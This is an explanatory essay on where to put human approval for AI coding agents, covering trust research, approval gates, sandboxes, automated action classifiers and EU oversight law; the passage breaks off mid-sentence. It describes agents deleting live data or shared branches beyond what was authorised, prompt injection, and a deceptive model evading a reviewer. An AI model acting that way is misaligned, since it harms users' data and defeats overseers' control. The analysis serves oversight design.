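# Too much automation and too much oversight in human-AI teams

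## The two failures and the boundary between them

*Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses "AI agent" to mean an autonomous system that can perceive its environment, reason about it and act in it. It defines a human-agent team as one in which people and agents pursue shared goals, divide responsibilities and keep coordinating as they work. A common example of an agent is a coding agent, a program that reads a company's source code, edits it, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, usually with a language model at its core.

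An *agency boundary* is the rule that sets which actions an agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which are off limits. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes an autonomous system's authority as "delegated and bounded", meaning that a person grants it and it has limits. At an *approval gate*, the agent stops until a person approves or refuses the action. Engineers say that the human is "in the loop" when every action needs approval, "on the loop" when a person watches and guides an agent that acts independently, and "out of the loop" when the agent acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions. For Hobbs and Li, the choice depends largely on time. Approval suits separate decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, but is unsuitable where people cannot decide fast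 enough.

A team can misplace the boundary in two ways. *Over-automation* means giving an agent more freedom than its record warrants or its users accept, so that failures lead people to abandon it or take the freedom back. *Over-oversight* means requiring approval so often that human attention limits how much work gets done and reviews get worse.

### A team with 200 actions a day

In a made-up example, a software team's coding agent proposes 200 actions a day, four of which would do real damage, such as running a delete command on the customer database instead of the test copy.

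| Kind of action | Per day | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files, running tests, editing a private copy of the code | 150 | 0 |
| Installing packages, changing shared settings, merging code into the team's main version | 40 | 2 |
| Deploying to the live system, changing or deleting customer data | 10 | 2 |

The team would need a record of past actions to fill in the right-hand column of this table. On the first day it has only 200 proposals that look much alike. Reviewing one proposal carefully takes three minutes, and one engineer can spare two hours a day for reviews. *Reviewer capacity*, the number of requests a person can examine in a period before the quality of review falls, is therefore 40 a day.

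### From early freedom to disuse

The agent does well in a demonstration, so the team lets it take all 200 actions alone. Four dangerous actions go through every day, and soon one of them causes a visible failure by deleting customer records.

Hobbs and Li write that people generally assume at first that automation is perfect, so any mistake quickly erodes their trust. They cite a study of a system that takes control of an aircraft to stop it from hitting the ground, in which one pilot said that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn it off. Although this is one pilot's prediction and not a measured rate, turning the system off could lead to deaths. Hobbs and Li report that it has saved 13 pilots since it entered the F-16 fleet in 2014. To limit the system's freedom to act, its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and it manoeuvres only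 after a human pilot would have.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) explains why lost trust is hard to win back. People learn what automation can do mostly by watching it work. When a system carries out actions rather than displaying information, they can watch it only while they rely on it. Once they stop, they get no new evidence that could rebuild their trust. In the experiments the paper reviews, a system that was unreliable at first got less trust and less use even after it had improved, while trust held up better when reliability started high and then fell. A system's worst behaviour also affected trust more than its average behaviour. A related idea in psychology is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even where it outperforms the alternative.

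The software team's manager may end up revoking the agent's access, or its engineers may quietly go back to doing things by hand. It is sensible to take the live database away from an agent that gets one in five actions on it wrong. But the team also loses the agent's help with the 150 harmless actions. Giving up that help is *disuse*, which means leaving a system unused although it would help.

None of this is inevitable. Lee and See also report that trust slowly recovers after a one-off fault, and that people keep relying on a faulty system when they know the fault and can work around it. A small unpredictable fault reduced trust more than a large constant one. Much of this evidence comes from simplified laboratory simulations, including one of a pasteurisation plant, so the direction of the effects is more likely to generalise than their size.

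Disuse can occur even when the automation has not failed. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Bainbridge attributed this to skill and status. Monitoring a machine is boring but very responsible work, and it gives operators no chance to maintain the skills that responsibility requires.

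### From constant approval to missed dangers

If the same team requires approval for everything, 200 requests at three minutes each take ten hours a day, and the engineer has two. Either 160 requests a day pile up while the agent waits, or the engineer speeds up to 36 seconds per request. Colleagues who need the work will push for the second. Bara (2026) describes the same problem in *HAIF*, a proposed framework for running human-AI teams. An AI system can generate a long report in seconds, but checking it takes hours, and teams that planned only for the generation time find that the backlog of checking takes up the time saved. Nobody has yet tested the framework in the field, but the calculation above does not depend on it.

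Approving then becomes a habit. Of the 200 requests, 196 should be approved, so an engineer who approves everything unread is right 98 per cent of the time and doesn't discover the four mistakes until something breaks. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many similar requests. It leads to *automation bias*, which is accepting a machine's output without adequate checking. Bara adds that AI output needs more scrutiny than human work but gets less because it looks polished.

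Bainbridge described the reviewer's position four decades earlier, in process plants and on flight decks. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the rest. Laboratory studies of vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Plants tried to force attention by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, and clicking "approve" demands much less of a reviewer than writing a log by hand.

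Bainbridge's deeper worry was that when a computer makes the decisions because it is faster and weighs more factors than a person could, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules. The monitor can judge only whether the decisions look acceptable, so Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task". This is only partly true for the software team, because an engineer who actually reads a delete command can see what it will delete. The half-hour limit also applies only loosely, since it concerns rare events on a quiet display, while the team's approval requests arrive constantly.

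Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 account of disuse is a closer match. They named false alarms as a common cause. Designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the condition is, so most alarms are false and people start ignoring them. If each approval request counts as an alarm, 49 out of 50 are false. By their account, the engineer would probably stop paying attention to the gate or find the setting that turns it off, and the safeguard would fall into disuse.

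### Reliability, trust and freedom

Arguments about how much to let an agent do tend to confuse reliability, freedom and trust. Reliability is how often the agent gets a given kind of action right, which is always in the private copy and eight times out of ten on the live system. Freedom is what the boundary permits the agent to do. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They distinguish it from reliance, which is behaviour.

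*Calibrated trust* matches the system's reliability on the task at hand. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. A person may trust one function and doubt another, or hold a single opinion of the whole machine.

Freedom can go wrong against either of the other two.

- **Freedom above reliability.** The team lets the agent deploy and change customer data alone. Two of those ten actions do damage every day, whatever anyone feels about the agent.
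- **Freedom above trust.** After the deletion the agent may still edit private copies, where it makes no dangerous mistakes, but the engineers no longer believe in its edits. They redo the work or switch the agent off.
- **Freedom below both.** The agent gets test runs right, everybody knows it, and it must still ask each time. Those requests make up three quarters of the queue. Given a careful look they would take seven and a half hours a day and catch nothing.

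The second case assumes that one bad deletion also lowers engineers' trust in the test runs, but there is evidence against this. In experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But how finely people made such distinctions depended on the information they had. A coding agent does all 200 things under one name and in one window, so engineers may not judge its deletions and test runs separately.

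One of these quantities can change without the others changing. A good demonstration raises trust without making the system more reliable, and trust may stay low after a failure even when a better model raises reliability. Hobbs and Li make a related point about aircraft, that people can use a system safely without trusting it and can trust a use that is unsafe. Trust also doesn't determine whether people use a system. Lee and See note that operators may trust automation but lack the time to engage it, and that people with high confidence in their own skill tend to favor manual control.

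Parasuraman and Riley distinguished *misuse* (relying on automation too much), *disuse* (relying on it too little), and *abuse* (designers and managers automating functions without due regard for the effect on human performance). Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. Over-automation is roughly abuse that ends in disuse. Over-oversight has no name in their scheme, although it produces misuse in a tired reviewer. In 2004, Lee and See examined the role of trust in misuse and disuse. They illustrated misuse with the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground, and disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

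### Norman's objection

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, accepted most of these observations but blamed poor feedback rather than "overautomation". In his main example, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in an outer engine in 1985. The autopilot compensated without alerting the crew until it reached the limit of what it could correct. The crew then had no time to work out the problem, and the aircraft dived 31,500 feet before they regained control.

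Norman asks the reader to imagine that the captain had handed the controls to the first officer. To the captain, this is also automation, since somebody else is flying, but a first officer would probably have mentioned that the plane needed more and more correction. Norman supports this with a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane came in too low at Cape Cod, and the first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated, because the captain hardly ever answered him anyway.

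The evidence consists of accident histories and a thought experiment, and Norman had only begun to plan a controlled test. The argument still changes what a team should look at after a failure. Another approval gate, the obvious response to a deleted table, gives a person a veto without necessarily giving them any information. If a request shows only a command and two buttons, the engineer is about as informed as the 747's crew. An agent that works alone but reports that it has retried the same database step six times, or that the row count is falling, may be safer, even with a looser boundary. The person also has to notice the information. In an informal re-run of another incident in a NASA simulator, a flight engineer missed the tilted control wheel that revealed the problem, even though he had read the accident report.

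The objection has limits. In the 747 the trouble built up slowly, and a remark would have helped. But a deletion takes effect at once and a report of it comes too late, so the boundary itself still matters for such actions. Feedback also takes attention. Norman warned against overusing alarms and against machines that nag like a back-seat driver, and he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build the natural running commentary he wanted. Language models can now produce such a commentary fluently, but Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, argues that their stated certainty is often a poor guide to when they are wrong. He also argues that a reassuring account encourages the supervisor to relax.

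Norman argued that automation causes the most trouble at an intermediate level, where it is capable enough to take over but not capable enough to handle what goes wrong. He later applied this argument to automated cars, saying that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there" because the people supervising it become complacent.

### Both failures at once

A team can suffer from both failures at once, so they are not opposite ends of one scale. Norman headed part of his paper "Simultaneously Too Much and Too Little", and a careless settings file can put the software team in the same position. The agent asks before each of its 150 harmless actions because that was the default, but it deploys to the live system without asking because somebody once added the deployment script to the list of permitted commands to save time.

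Too much oversight can also turn into too much automation. When the engineer approves actions by habit, the agent is in practice unsupervised, even though all 200 actions officially require approval. The engineer approves the deletion, customers notice, and the team loses trust in an agent it believed it was supervising closely. If the team then adds more approval steps, the engineer reviews each action even less carefully. Bara observes that whether a team delegates too little or too much, the error isn't visible until its consequences appear.

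The remedies conflict as well. Hallsworth distinguishes the exhaustion of checking too much from the inattention of having too little to do, and notes that one person can experience both on the same day. Exhaustion calls for giving each person less to supervise and protected time away from supervising, while inattention calls for practice and more engagement with the task. In a similar example from *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a synthesis of research from several professions, detailed explanations added to make a system more transparent can overload readers and so reinforce automation bias.

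For the same reason, no single number describes a boundary. The *escalation rate*, for example, is the share of an agent's actions that goes to a person. Two teams may each send 40 of 200 actions to their engineer, a rate of 20 per cent. Reviewing them takes two hours, which is all the engineer can handle. In one team, the 40 include all four dangerous actions. In the other, all 40 are test runs, so the review gives the engineer no chance to stop a dangerous action.

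## Ways to decide which actions need a person

The software team's engineer can carefully review 40 of the agent's 200 daily actions, so the team needs a rule that puts the four dangerous ones among those 40. Such rules have seven main designs, and most products combine several. A team can also apply *staged autonomy* to any of them, giving the agent more freedom as evidence of its reliability accumulates and less after failures.

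### Approval of every action

The simplest rule is to require an engineer's approval before every action, but at 200 requests a day this results in too much oversight. In any design that keeps an approval step, the team must also decide what the engineer can do at that step.

*Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, from Amazon's cloud-computing division AWS, illustrates two options with an agent that books time off for employees. Under *user confirmation*, the application shows the function the agent is about to call and the values it has filled in, and the employee presses Confirm or Reject. Under *return of control*, the agent prepares the request but leaves the application to carry it out, and the employee gets an editable form. In the example, the employee notices that the leave starts on a Sunday, corrects the date and submits the form.

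Return of control lets a person edit a request as well as reject it. The software team's engineer could redirect a delete command to the test copy instead of refusing it and waiting for another proposal. But return of control takes more work to build, and the agent's checks don't cover any changes the person makes. In the AWS example, the agent confirms that an employee who wants three days off has five left. If the employee then changes the three to 100, only the application's checks can stop the request. Editing also takes longer than pressing a button, so it uses more of the engineer's two hours.

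AWS proposes requiring confirmation for only some actions. Its agent looks up an employee's leave balance without asking, but needs confirmation to book, change or cancel leave.

### Approval of a plan

With plan approval, the agent writes a plan before it starts. The engineer reads the plan, changes it if necessary and approves it, and the agent then carries it out without asking for further approval. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, lists plan review among the controls it builds for users.

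Suppose the 200 actions belong to ten tasks of about 20 actions each, and a plan takes ten minutes to read. The engineer then spends 100 minutes a day reading plans, which fits into two hours. A plan is also easier to understand than an isolated command. If the agent has misunderstood the goal and is about to migrate the wrong customer's data, the engineer can find out before any work begins.

Plan approval is much weaker at preventing mistakes in carrying out a sound plan. A reviewer could sensibly approve "Remove the old test records", but the agent could later delete records from the live database instead of the test copy, with no further check to stop it. The plan may also go out of date, because an agent uses the result of each step to choose the next. Plan approval therefore risks over-automation between the approval and the end of the task. A team can reduce this risk by turning the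 approved plan into a list of permitted operations and making the agent stop when it needs anything else.

### Rules written in advance

With allow and deny rules, an ordinary program, rather than a person or a language model, compares each proposed action with lists that people wrote beforehand. It runs what the allow list covers, refuses what the deny list covers and sends the rest to a person. The software team could allow file reads, test runs and edits to the private copy, which would take 150 requests out of the queue. It could also forbid deletions in the live database, and the program would apply that ban the same way however many requests it had already handled that day.

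Rules can conflict, so the team also has to decide which one takes precedence. In a claims-processing example from AWS, one policy lets an agent act alone on routine cases but requires a person to approve exceptions. A prohibition overrides any permission that conflicts with it. Under this rule, a colleague who permits a whole deployment script to save time can't accidentally cancel a ban on deleting customer data.

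Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, extend written rules from single actions to whole runs. They call the full record of a run, including the agent's actions and people's decisions, a trace, written τ. A specification *S* defines a "behavioral envelope", the set of traces it permits:

E_S = {τ : Permitted_S(τ) = 1}

The agent may propose any action, but the surrounding software carries out only those that keep the run inside E_S. This matters when two actions are harmless separately but harmful together. Reading the customer table and sending a request to an outside website may each be acceptable, but sending the request after reading the table could leak it. A rule about traces can forbid that sequence, and it can also cap spending, running time or the number of helper agents.

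In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the software between an agent and its tools can allow an action, block it, send it to a person, or "sanitize" it, which means letting it through after a change such as removing customers' names. A separate program checks every request for wider permissions against the specification, so the component that coordinates the agents can't increase its own authority. Luo and Leon-Garcia limit the guarantee to constraints that software can evaluate reliably. A program can count helper agents exactly, but recognising confidential text may require a trained classifier, which will sometimes be wrong. An agent that stays inside the envelope may also do poor work.

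Rules about commands are hard to write because a short rule can permit a lot. A team that allows every command beginning with `python` has allowed any program the agent can write in Python, including one that empties the customer table. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a feature of its coding agent Codex, recommends narrow rules such as `cargo test`, which runs a project's tests, because broad rules often erase the boundary they are part of. But narrow rules miss many commands the team didn't foresee, and each of those becomes a request for approval. An engineer who tires of the requests can easily add a broad rule, so a team can go from too much oversight to too much automation by editing one line of a settings file.

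### Containment

Containment limits what the agent can reach. The team runs the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that holds a copy of the code but has no connection to the live database or the internet. The agent can act freely inside the sandbox but must ask a person when it needs something outside it.

All 150 harmless actions can run in the sandbox. The other 50 reach outside it because they download packages, change shared settings or access the live system. Reviewing them takes two and a half hours, half an hour more than the engineer has. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises changing the sandbox's boundary, for example by adding a neighbouring folder that the work regularly uses.

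According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, since someone must configure each new capability and any need for network access breaks the isolation. Some actions, such as a payment or an email to a customer, can't be sandboxed because they have to reach the outside world to be useful. Code written in the sandbox also leaves it, along with any faults, once the team merges and deploys it.

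The usual failure is too much oversight at the edge of the sandbox, and people may respond by removing the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Codex users who found the restrictions frustrating and switched to a "Full Access" mode, in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything.

### Tiers by impact and reversibility

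A team can also sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Reads and private edits run without approval. Merges and package installations do too, but they go into a log for later review. Deployments and changes to customer data wait for approval. The engineer then has only ten requests a day, which take half an hour in total.

This sorting leaves two dangerous actions from the middle row of the table without review. If both are bad merges, a colleague can restore the earlier version the next morning. But if one installs a malicious package, the package may copy the company's passwords within a second, and uninstalling it won't undo the theft. Reversibility also depends on the setting. Deleting a database table may be a disaster if there is no backup, but only a nuisance if there is one from an hour ago.

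The engineer has time for 40 requests, so a better rule would send the ten live-system actions and the 30 least reversible of the middle 40. The other ten of the middle 40, which would skip review, might install packages that the project already lists as dependencies. If those ten are harmless, all four dangerous actions reach the engineer, and one request in ten is dangerous instead of one in 50. With fewer false alarms, the engineer should take each request more seriously, if Parasuraman and Riley were right about why people ignore alarms.

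Microsoft proposed a similar approach in its response to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, with only higher-impact or uncertain actions going to human reviewers. Checking for uncertainty could catch an odd action in a tier that normally runs freely, but uncertainty is hard to measure. If the agent rates its own uncertainty, it will send the engineer the deletions it marks as doubtful and carry out those it wrongly marks as safe. Singapore's governance framework for agents lists four triggers for human review: high stakes, irreversibility, behaviour that departs from the normal pattern, and limits that users set themselves. The last two avoid the problem of agents rating their own uncertainty.

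If people sort actions into tiers too hastily, they may put an action in too low a tier, where it gets less oversight than it needs. After an incident, the obvious reaction is to move more kinds of action into the approval tier. If nobody ever moves any back, the approval queue grows back to its old length.

### An automated checker

An *automated checker* is a second AI system or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions in place of a person. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one in its *auto mode*, which Anthropic describes in detail. It sorts each action in order:

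1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, run at once. So do actions that match a user's narrow rules. Auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run at once, because people can review and reverse them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere.

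The classifier is a language model that works in two passes. The first pass is quick, answers only yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a slower pass reasons through the same material to filter out false alarms.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification ("the user already approved this") can't influence the decision. It also removes the results that tools return, such as the text of files and web pages, because they may contain a *prompt injection*, which is text that an attacker planted to redirect the agent. A separate program scans these results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning if they look like an attack. Without the results, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up or made up a name that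 the user never mentioned, such as "job abc123" in a command to cancel that job. Anthropic has since given the classifier some specific facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

More than twenty default rules describe what to block. They cover destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. Teams can add rules, declare which outside services they trust, and write exceptions.

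Much of the difficulty is in deciding what the user has authorised. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for honest mistakes and for overeagerness, where an agent pursues the user's goal in ways the user would not accept. In one case from its internal log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Auto mode should block this because the request was vague, the deletion was permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Anthropic prompts the classifier to treat anything the agent chose itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

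Deciding which actions need a person is harder when one agent delegates to another, because the second agent receives the assignment as though a user had written it, so everything in it appears authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the assignment when the first agent makes it, and checks the second agent's actions again when it returns its results.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the session returns to manual approval. If the agent is running where no person can answer, the program ends. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do so must leave auto mode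 or run the command personally. Organisations can add other actions that the classifier must never approve.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026, unless users or administrators had already chosen another setting. It was still optional for Enterprise customers and for people using Claude Code through Anthropic's API or a cloud provider. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most other Claude apps on the same three plans the following week.

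On the software team, auto mode would let file reads and private edits through immediately. Test runs are shell commands, so they would go to the classifier unless the team had a narrow rule for them. Nearly all of the 50 riskier actions would go to the classifier too. Suppose the engineer asks the agent to clear out old test records, and it issues a delete command that names the live database. If the classifier detects the mismatch, it blocks the command, and the agent tries again on the test copy. If all four dangerous actions go this way at different times of day, the engineer might review nothing. But if the classifier misses the mismatch, the deletion runs, so an automated checker still risks over-automation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which for this team would mean keeping an approval gate for the ten actions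 on the live system.

OpenAI released a similar design, Auto-review, for Codex in April 2026. When the agent asks to act outside its sandbox, a reviewer agent decides in place of a person. The reviewer doesn't examine actions inside the sandbox or widen its limits. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, and it can look up missing facts. This gives it more context but also exposes it to text an attacker may have planted. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. The user can then approve a single retry of one refused action, but the reviewer may refuse it again.

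One reason to separate the two jobs, according to Trębacz and colleagues, is that training optimises the main agent to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to answer the narrower question. They also warn that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because it could make its requests look innocent or do harm inside the sandbox.

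### Free running with a person able to interrupt

In the loosest design, the agent takes all 200 actions alone while a person watches and can pause, redirect or stop it. The stop control must be outside the agent's reach, or a malfunctioning agent could disable it. The control can also allow the person to slow the agent down or cut off its access to one database instead of shutting it down.

If the agent keeps launching expensive test machines, the engineer has an afternoon to notice the rising bill and step in. For deletions and other actions that take effect at once, the team needs a backup or a ten-minute delay during which the engineer can cancel the action.

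The person also has to be watching. An engineer who follows a log of mostly harmless actions faces the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described, and one who looks away for an hour has in effect approved everything that happened in that time. Free running therefore risks over-automation. Having someone read every line of the log to prevent this takes as much attention as an approval gate would, and the engineer still can't stop an action before it starts.

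### Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi on the overseer

None of the seven designs addresses whether the person can still judge the actions that reach them. In their position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agent systems make this less likely. Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they connect decades of automation research to AI agents.

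They argue for supervising agents during a run because nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take, so testing beforehand leaves gaps, and because reading the finished output misses many errors. But the supervisor is usually also the user, who wants the job done. The supervisor must keep track of the agent's plan, its tools, its reasoning and the likely consequences of its actions, and this information arrives faster than anyone can read it. People cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

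Long use makes this worse. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, an engineer who no longer writes database changes gradually loses the skill needed to spot a bad one, and a newcomer may never acquire it. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop in model training. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which make careless approval easier still. This could happen without any developer wanting careless users, as long as what people approve differs from what is correct.

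Automation research supports the claim that passive monitoring weakens attention. The evidence on lasting loss of skill is weaker, because it comes partly from other uses of AI, such as writing essays with a chatbot, and partly from people's own accounts of their work. Applying that evidence to engineers who supervise coding agents is reasonable, but it is still an inference.

They propose remedies for both developers and employers. Developers should add deliberate friction at important moments. For example, the engineer might have to write down which records to delete before seeing the agent's delete command. The engineer could also be asked to state the assumption behind an approval, or to choose among several options instead of accepting or rejecting one proposal. The interface could also group related actions, so that the engineer reviews a complete change instead of 20 fragments.

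Employers should rotate people between supervising and other work, enforce breaks and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI. Reviewers should not gain from approving quickly. Employers can also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watch for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that people may adjust their behaviour to whatever their employer measures.

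Friction takes up some of the reviewer's attention, which it is meant to protect. If writing down an expectation adds two minutes to a three-minute review, the engineer can handle 24 requests a day instead of 40. The team has time to do this for the ten live-system actions but not for all 200, so some other design has to shorten the queue first. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend reserving people's attention for decisions that need human judgement. They note early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance, which gives vendors a commercial reason to leave friction out.

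Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent needs a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but point out that an explanation may be wrong, that a tired reader may not use it, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that nobody has demonstrated the advances this would need, and that models trained on the approvals of worn-out reviewers may learn to encourage careless approval.

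The argument for an automated checker differs from these objections, though it accepts much of their diagnosis. In making auto mode the default, Anthropic reasoned that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work. Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve commands they don't fully understand because they are tired or lack expertise. If people review this way, a checker only needs to do better than a hurried engineer, even if it can't match a careful one, and it doesn't tire during a session. Experiments are needed to show whether checkers do better.

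Mitchell and colleagues give automated checks a smaller role. They would have machines verify properties that require no judgement, and they suggest "guardian agents" that alert people when oversight is deteriorating. Auto mode's classifier does need judgement, because it must decide whether a vague request covers a particular deletion. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether machines should interpret a user's intentions.

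Using an automatic checker also affects the person who remains. When auto mode returns a session to manual approval after three blocks, the engineer inherits a problem the agent couldn't solve, perhaps after an hour of not following the work. Bainbridge's operator, left with the tasks that automation couldn't handle, was in much the same position. A defender of the checker can reply that an engineer clicking through 200 prompts wasn't following the work either, and that a rare request may get more attention because it is rare. This reply is strong for the 150 harmless actions, where frequent approval teaches the engineer almost nothing, but weaker for the ten on the live system, where the engineer needs to stay competent and a mistake may be permanent. Using a checker for the first group and an approval gate with deliberate friction for the second would answer much of both arguments, provided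 the team also sets aside time for engineers to practise.

### The European rule and Green's objection

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes systems used in hiring, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. A coding agent used for ordinary business software would not normally be in this category.

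The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it operates. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate, they must enable the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
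- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. An agent might comply if it runs freely under a competent person who can stop it, or if it has an automated checker and people can still oversee the whole system. But for most remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

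These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (*The National Law Review*, July 2026).

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the best-known objection to such mandates, predates the Act. Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that evidence suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies assign to them. Green also argued that the policies do harm, because a nominal human check makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable. Agencies and vendors can then adopt the system with a false sense of security and avoid responsibility when it hurts someone.

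Article 14 partly addresses the complaint, since it calls for *effective* oversight and mentions automation bias by name. But making people aware of a bias does not remove it. Mitchell and colleagues, citing Green, observe that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but contain little about whether they realistically can.

Green would instead place the burden on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Green was writing about algorithms that inform official decisions, and a software company has no equivalent public process. The company could still adopt the requirement for evidence. For example, before relying on an approval gate to protect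 the customer database, it could test whether its engineer stops a planted delete command.

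## Models of approval when human attention is limited

Suppose an agent proposes an action that has a chance *p* of causing harm, and the harm would cost *L*. Asking a person costs *c*, which is mostly the reviewer's time, and the reviewer catches a harmful action with probability *q*. If the agent goes ahead alone, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the team pays *c* for certain and still suffers the loss when the reviewer misses the harm, so the expected cost is *c + pL(1 − q)*. Asking is cheaper when

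p·L·q > c

Suppose an agent proposes an action with a 0.5 per cent chance of doing $2,000 of damage, an expected loss of $10. Reviewing it takes three minutes of somebody's time at $40 an hour, which costs $2. A careful reviewer who catches 80 per cent of harmful actions prevents $8 of expected damage, so the review is worthwhile. A reviewer who skims and catches 15 per cent prevents only $1.50, and the team would do better to let the agent proceed. The review breaks even at a catch rate of 20 per cent.

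The formula treats a poor reviewer as a reason to ask less often, but it compares only two options. A team that can't trust its reviewer could also forbid the action and lose whatever it would have achieved, or find a way to make the reviews better. The formula also leaves out the loss from refusing good actions, and using it requires an estimate of *p*, which a team doesn't have on its first day.

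If every dangerous action costs the software team $2,000, a careful review of a live-system action is worth $320, since one in five is dangerous. For package installations, merges and shared settings, where one in 20 is dangerous, a review is worth $80. Reviewing a file read is worth nothing. The rule therefore favours reviewing 50 actions a day, which takes two and a half hours, but the engineer has only two. When there isn't time for every worthwhile review, the cost of each one rises from $2 to the value of the review it displaces. The sensible policy is to rank actions by *p·L·q* per minute of reviewing and work down the list until the time is gone.

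### Waiting for an answer

Time spent waiting also belongs in *c*. In the simplest textbook queue, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one person answers them in order at an average rate μ, with review times that also vary at random. The mean time from request to answer, including the review itself, is

1/(μ − λ)

A reviewer who needs a minute for each request can handle 60 an hour. At 50 arrivals an hour, the average request takes 6 minutes to get an answer. At 57 it takes 20 minutes, so a 14 per cent increase in requests more than triples the delay. At 60 the queue grows without limit. At 57 an hour the reviewer is still idle for an average of three minutes an hour, but only when no requests are waiting, so that time can't be used to handle later bursts.

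Each request also delays the ones behind it. Going from 49 to 50 arrivals an hour adds about 33 minutes to the total waiting time of all the requests that arrive in an hour. Going from 56 to 57 adds five hours. If an hour of held-up work costs the team $2, the extra request costs $10 in delay, which is more than the $8 the review is worth. A rule that prices each request separately leaves out the delay to other requests.

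The formula overstates the problem for a team with one agent, because an agent waiting for approval sends no further requests. It fits better when many agents share a reviewer. It also assumes that the reviewer keeps the same pace and takes the same care as the queue grows, which seems unlikely. At 57 requests an hour, an average of 19 are waiting, and an engineer can shorten that queue by reading less of each request.

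### A reviewer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, lets the catch rate fall with the number of requests. An independent researcher, he calls it the reviewer's reliability *r*, and it depends on ℓ, the number of requests the person has reviewed so far:

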